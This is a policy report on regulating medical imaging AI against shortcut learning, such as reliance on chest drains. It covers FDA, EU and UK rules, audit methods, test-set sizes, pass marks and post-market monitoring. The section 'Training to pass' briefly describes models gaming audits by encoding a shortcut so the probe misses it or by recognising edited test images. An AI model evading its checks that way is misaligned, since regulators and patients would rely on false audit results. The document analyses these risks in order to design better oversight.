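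In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of these products, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper sets no requirements, but it proposes judging risk on two scales, one for how independently the product acts and one for how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

The paper also suggests that developers of foundation models used in medical products could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about those models. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) quotes a partner at the law firm who compares this to drug regulators learning about a medicine's gel capsule from the capsule's manufacturer. The information could help a reviewer check whether the underlying model learned from biased images, but hospitals and outside researchers would have no access to it.

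The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) describes responses from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but asks the FDA to refine them. It warns that a system poorly matched to risk could delay patients' access to useful products and discourage investment. It also wants the rules to account for clinicians' oversight and what is practical in a hospital.

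Provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for safety and performance, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They argue that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products. This is largely true for shortcuts, because the developer usually has the training data and the model's activations, while a hospital may have only the output. But the developer may not know at what stage of care a hospital will use the tool.

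### Europe, Britain and the shared principles

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation has applied to imaging software since May 2021. Software that informs a diagnosis is usually in class IIa or higher, so its maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The maker must supply clinical evidence that the product works as intended and keep collecting evidence after it goes on sale. These duties apply to devices in general, and the Regulation has no specific rule on shortcuts or on results broken down by scanner.

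The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Developers will have to use training and test data that suit the intended patients and setting, examine the data for biases that could affect people's health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. A hospital-specific trace linked to a diagnosis could count as such a bias, and a dataset check such as G-AUDIT would be one way to look for it. But the Act lets developers choose the method, and a check of the data can't show whether the finished model relies on the trace.

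Under the Act as adopted, these duties would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as August 2028. A month later, it proposed removing medical devices from the direct scope of these duties and addressing AI through device law instead. The duties don't yet apply to imaging products on either timetable.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces regulations from 2002 that were based on older EU directives. Great Britain also accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark, so a developer can often use the same evidence in both markets. Since 2024, the MHRA has worked with developers through its AI Airlock programme to test how the rules apply to new AI products. In October 2026, its officials and their US counterparts discussed rules better suited to generative AI,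 according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

In 2021, the FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada agreed on ten principles of good machine learning practice, and an international forum of device regulators published its own version in January 2025. One principle is that training and test data should be independent, which includes checking for shared patients, equipment and sites. Another is that tests should reflect clinical conditions, including important subgroups and possible confounders. A third, which the FDA cites in its draft guidance, is to evaluate the doctor and the software as a team. The European study of ProScan did this, so it could show that doctors found more disease with the software but not how often the software itself was wrong. The principles aren't binding, and they let developers choose which confounders to test.

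## What could regulators require?

Regulators could go beyond the present rules in at least six ways. The table sets out the options from lightest to heaviest.

| Requirement | What it could catch | Main cost | Who would do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written list of plausible confounders, with a test for each | Shortcuts that clinicians or engineers can think of | Expert time | Developer, with clinicians |
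| A test set labelled for equipment, treatment and site | Poor performance in patients without the feature | Finding and labelling uncommon cases | Developer or a public body |
| Pass marks on subgroup or counterfactual tests | Strong reliance on a known shortcut | Larger test sets, and good models that fail by chance | Regulator sets the mark, developer runs the test |
| A concept audit reported with its false-alarm rate | Reliance on listed concepts, and some candidates nobody listed | Training extra models to measure the audit's errors | Developer |
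| Independent testers with access to model internals | Faults the developer overlooked or left out | Fees, delay and security | Laboratories or existing device assessors |
| Monitoring after release | Shortcuts that fail when equipment or care changes | Following up diagnoses for years | Hospitals and developer |

### A list of suspects

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, give the fullest account of how to draw up such a list and test it. They adapted a general method for auditing AI inside companies, and their version has five steps:

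1. Scoping. The auditors write down what the product is for, how it should help patients, and which errors would be unacceptable.
2. Mapping. They trace how images reach the model and what doctors do with its output, and list what could go wrong at each point.
3. Collecting evidence. They gather test images, a description of the training data, earlier results and, if possible, the model.
4. Testing. They examine individual errors, measure performance in subgroups, and try to make the model fail with altered or difficult images.
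5. Reflection. They decide whether to keep using the model, retrain it, restrict it or withdraw it, and plan the next audit.

There are too many possible confounders to check them all, so auditors rank the risks by how severe each failure would be, how often it would occur and how easily staff would notice it. An audit of a hip fracture detector scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4. On that scale, an auditor might give chest drains 4 for severity and 3 for frequency, and left-right markers 2 for severity and 4 for frequency. Multiplying the scores gives 12 for drains and 8 for markers, so the auditor would label drains first. Liu and colleagues warn that these numbers only rank the risks and don't measure safety.

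The hip audit also showed why a regulator that asks for a list should ask for a review of errors too. Looking through the detector's errors, the auditors noticed many patients with abnormal bones or joints. They then labelled every such patient in the test set and found an error rate of 50% among them, compared with 2.5% overall. Abnormal bones aren't necessarily a shortcut, but a radiologist had noticed the chest drains through the same kind of review.

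An audit mainly takes time from people who understand both medicine and machine learning, and Liu and colleagues report concerns that such clinicians are rare. They leave open who should run the audit but want developers and users to do it together. The provider groups that Vaidya describes would have developers do the evaluation. Developers can start the list, with help from a dataset check such as G-AUDIT, but clinical staff know about habits that a developer may not. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a skin cancer dataset in which one of the two clinics regularly placed rulers beside lesions to track their growth.

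### How many patients does a test need?

To test for each item on the list, auditors need images labelled with more than the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues want them to have labels for demographic details and hospital procedures. Public evidence of such testing is still uncommon. Salih and colleagues searched 1,105 FDA summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 130 (12%) contained evidence about performance or bias in different patient groups, and 174 (16%) described validation across several sites, devices or datasets. Among the 519 summaries they analysed in detail, the share with evidence about patient groups rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025.

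The size of the test set depends on how precise the answer must be. If *p* is the expected sensitivity and *d* is the acceptable margin of error, the number of diseased patients needed for 95% confidence is about:

- *n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points requires *n* = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025, or about 246 patients. For the drain shortcut, all of them must have a collapsed lung and no drain. If 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, as in the invented example, the developer needs about 1,230 patients with the disease to find 246 without a drain. If 5% of X-rays in the archive show a collapsed lung, the developer must search about 24,600 X-rays.

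At one minute per image, checking 1,230 X-rays for drains would take about 20 hours. Checking all 24,600 for a collapsed lung would take 410 hours, although existing radiology reports could save much of that time. Testing combinations of features requires far more patients. To test a model on patients without drains who were imaged on a scanner that takes a tenth of the images, a developer would need about 12,300 patients with a collapsed lung. A public body could reduce the total work by building one labelled test set for all products that detect the same disease.

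### Where to put the pass mark

A regulator could make approval depend on these measurements. For example, it could require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in patients without drains to be at least 75%. If a developer tested a model with a true sensitivity of 80% on 246 such patients, the model would fail about half the time, because any result below 80% would put the lower end under 75%. To pass nine times out of ten, the developer would need about 700 patients without drains, which means starting with about 3,500 patients with a collapsed lung.

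Liu and colleagues caution against treating subgroup results as definitive, because the groups are small and testing many of them produces false alarms. They recommend confirming a suspicious result in a larger sample. Pass marks therefore suit a few features that the developer and regulator choose beforehand. For products already in use, Liu and colleagues discuss a hard stop threshold, a minimum performance level that the hospital and other parties agree on in advance. The hospital stops using the product if its performance falls below that level.

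Counterfactual tests also need a realistic limit on how much a network's output may change. In the experiments by Weng and colleagues, adding or removing a pacemaker changed a network's output by 0.12 on average, even when the network had no reason to use pacemakers. That network would have failed a test with a limit of 0.10.

Sharp limits can also distort what companies build. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that the FDA's proposed risk scales for generative AI may lead manufacturers to design products around category boundaries instead of actual risk. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the measured sensitivity and its margin of error, so that hospitals can tell a narrow pass from a comfortable one.

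### Auditing the audit

None of the proposals discussed here would make concept audits compulsory. A regulator that wanted to require them would first need to know how often they are wrong. To measure false alarms, a developer can train copies of the model on data where drains and diagnosis are unrelated, then run the audit on each copy. To measure misses, the developer can run the audit on other copies with a planted shortcut. Rane and colleagues used both kinds of test for ICON.

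The false-alarm rate has to be set for the audit as a whole. If an auditor tests 20 concepts and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound model is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. To keep that chance at 10%, each test's rate must be about 0.5%.

Measuring an audit's false-alarm rate requires testing it on many models. Even if the audit raises no false alarms on 30 sound copies of a model, its true rate could be almost 10%. Training 30 copies of a small X-ray network is affordable, but few companies could afford to train 30 copies of a large foundation model. Hospitals and outside testers usually can't train the copies at all, because they lack the training data.

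Concept audits can examine concepts that are hard to edit in an image, and some versions can suggest features that nobody had listed. But a careful audit with concept activation vectors (CAVs) couldn't determine whether a melanoma network relied on rulers. For now, regulators could reasonably require developers to report a concept audit and its error rates, but it is too early to make approval depend on the result.

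### Who gets to look inside?

Developers have a commercial interest in a good result, so a regulator could require someone else to run the tests. People disagree about how much access that auditor needs. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs miss too much. With access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, auditors can interpret it more thoroughly and run stronger tests. Documents about its training and data help them choose which tests to run.

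*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to a system's outputs as the minimum, and points out that testing them shows how the system would behave in practice. Liu and colleagues argue that testers can get most of the benefit by running new cases through the model, and that access to its code and parameters is rarely possible because of intellectual property concerns.

Whether a tester needs access to a model's activations depends on the shortcut. A tester can use outputs alone to check whether the model relies on chest drains, given good edited images or enough real patients without drains. Without activations, it is harder to search for shortcuts that nobody suspects or to check a developer's concept audit. Regulators could sensibly require any developer who submits a concept audit as evidence to let an independent tester repeat it.

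*Misaligned by design*, a proposal about generative AI in primary care, argues that no new agency is needed. Nordic medicines agencies, the EU's notified bodies and primary-care research networks would work together through regional centres to audit datasets, run stress tests and monitor performance, much as a proposed network of assurance laboratories would in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reviews other frameworks, including one in which hospital teams evaluate a product and third parties also review it.

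Independent testers would need a common method. *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide*, which compares American and South Korean guidelines, notes that health AI still lacks widely shared standards for this kind of testing. Two laboratories could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model. Developers who could choose which laboratory to pay would have a reason to pick the more lenient one.

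### Watching the product in use

Monitoring after release has the broadest official support. In the UK, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published recommendations for a new regulatory framework in September. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules are sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026).

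HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission concluded existing rules suit products that change little and that regulators can assess at one point in time. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) lists continuous monitoring in real use among the Commission's recommendations. Another is to authorise products in stages, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to a learner driver's L-plates. In October, the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

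In its discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, describes the monitoring methods under consideration in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), including repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for a decline in performance. Lenz says the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice and may need new legal powers for some of the monitoring. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests formal policy could be months or years away.

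Monitoring can expose a shortcut that stops working, for example when a hospital replaces its scanners. It is much less useful for a shortcut that relies on chest drains, which will probably stay just as common, so the hospital would have to track untreated patients separately. It would also need their true diagnoses, and Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals don't routinely collect these for every case.

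Even then, a hospital that sees 100 untreated collapsed lungs a year would need about two and a half years to reach 246 cases, while ten such hospitals pooling their results would need about three months. Either way, a model that detects only drains would have missed all 246 patients by then. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing for a known shortcut before release.

### Would an audit give false assurance?

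Critics could object that hospitals will trust a model too much once it has passed an audit. To test this objection with invented numbers, suppose that 30 of 100 models have a shortcut, and half of those shortcuts are of types nobody suspects. An audit catches 80% of the known types and none of the unknown ones, and it wrongly flags 10% of the models without a shortcut.

| Models | Number | Flagged | Cleared |
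|---|---|---|---|
| Known type of shortcut | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Unknown type of shortcut | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| No shortcut | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Total | 100 | 19 | 81 |

Of the 81 models that the audit clears, 18 (22%) still have a shortcut, compared with 30% of models before the audit. A hospital therefore could not assume that a cleared model is free of shortcuts.

Better tests for known shortcuts would help only a little. An audit that caught every known type and raised no false alarms would clear 85 models, and 15 of them (18%) would still have a shortcut. The original audit would do slightly better than that if it also caught 5 of those 15, because 13 of the 76 models it cleared (17%) would then have a shortcut. Regulators should therefore put some effort into error reviews and other searches that don't start from a list.

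Whether the audit does harm depends on what hospitals do next. Suppose hospitals' own checks catch half of all models with a shortcut, whatever the type.

| What happens | Models with a shortcut that reach patients |
|---|---|
| Hospital checks only | 15 |
| Audit only, because hospitals stop checking | 18 |
| Audit followed by hospital checks | 9 |

The objection is right if hospitals drop their own checks, because more faulty models reach patients than with no audit. If hospitals keep checking, the audit prevents 6 more faulty models from reaching patients. A regulator could reduce the risk by replacing the word "cleared" with a list of the shortcuts tested, the result for each, and a statement that the audit can't rule out others.

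### Training to pass

A developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it. This is good if the model stops relying on drains. But the model may switch to another shortcut, or keep using drains but encode them in a way the audit's probe can't detect. Tests of the model's output are harder to game, although a model could learn to recognise edited images.

Test data kept secret from developers would help regulators catch shortcuts. *Online Symptom Checkers* supports independent benchmarking of apps that suggest a diagnosis, and cites a recommendation for a national set of real patient histories "which is not shared with suppliers". An equivalent for X-rays would include real patients who have a drain without the diagnosis it usually accompanies, and others who have the diagnosis without a drain.

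Developers shouldn't be able to resubmit a model until it passes. If an audit catches 80% of models with a known shortcut, each model with that shortcut has a 20% chance of passing. A developer who submits five retrained copies that all have the shortcut has a 67% chance that at least one will pass, if the results are independent. The regulator should therefore record every attempt, including the failures.

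### Trade secrets and closed models

Companies may refuse to reveal a model's weights or training images because competitors could copy them. Liu and colleagues consider access to the full training data a low priority. They ask developers for a detailed description of the data and a way to run new cases through the model. Both would reveal much less. An independent tester could also examine the model's activations on the company's computers, under a confidentiality agreement.

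The problem is harder when the company selling the product doesn't control the model. Many generative products send their inputs to another company's foundation model and receive only the output. MedTech Dive reports that this could make it difficult for both the device developer and the FDA to know how the model works. The FDA has proposed voluntary, confidential files for foundation models, but these wouldn't authorise a model for medical use, and the device company would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness itself (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

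A voluntary file can't guarantee a concept audit, because a foundation model company can decline to submit the file or leave out what the auditor needs. The device company can still test the finished product with edited images and labelled subgroups. Regulators should accept these tests in place of a concept audit but require equally strong evidence. Otherwise, companies could easily avoid scrutiny by building on a closed model.

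Updates are another risk. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that generative products may change when the underlying model does, and an audit of the old version is weak evidence about the new one. According to Covington, the FDA has asked how device companies could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. A contract that keeps the audited version available until the device company has tested its replacement would address most of this problem.

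### The burden on small developers and hospitals

A large company can spread the cost of a 24,600-image search over many products, but a start-up may have only one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants requirements to rise gradually with risk and the FDA to develop its evaluation standards with industry. Gradual requirements make sense here. Regulators could require only a tested list of confounders for a tool that reorders a radiologist's worklist, and add independent testing for one that reports normal X-rays without a doctor's review. A developer's small size is a weaker reason for an exemption, because a missed collapsed lung is just as dangerous whoever made the tool.

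Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should create a separate regulatory framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both treating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. The centres often have the records and staff to test for shortcuts locally, but a model trained at one hospital can still learn to rely on signs of which scanner or department the data came from.

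Small clinics have the least capacity to test AI. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes a pilot programme, launched in 2024 with philanthropic money, in which larger institutions help four community health centres and one community hospital in the United States evaluate AI products. Such help would matter more if regulators moved more of the testing to after release.

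### Rejecting a useful model

In the invented audit, 7 of the 19 flagged models had no shortcut. Other flagged models might use a correlated feature that is legitimate evidence, such as age in a model for Alzheimer's disease. Automatically rejecting flagged models would deprive patients of accurate tools, so regulators should instead require a further test on patients for whom the feature is misleading.

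*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* points out that doctors widely prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. By the same logic, a regulator could approve an accurate model without asking which features it uses, and then monitor it as it would a drug. But Liu and colleagues note that every patient who takes a drug receives the same molecule, while a model's output depends on small variations between images, including irrelevant ones. They even count a correct diagnosis as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed route, because that suggests it will make mistakes later.

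That is a good reason to investigate a shortcut, but a weaker one for rejecting every model that relies on it somewhat. Suppose a model gives higher scores to images that show a drain, but also finds 80% of collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. If doctors find fewer without the model, rejecting it because it responds to drains could leave more of those patients undiagnosed.
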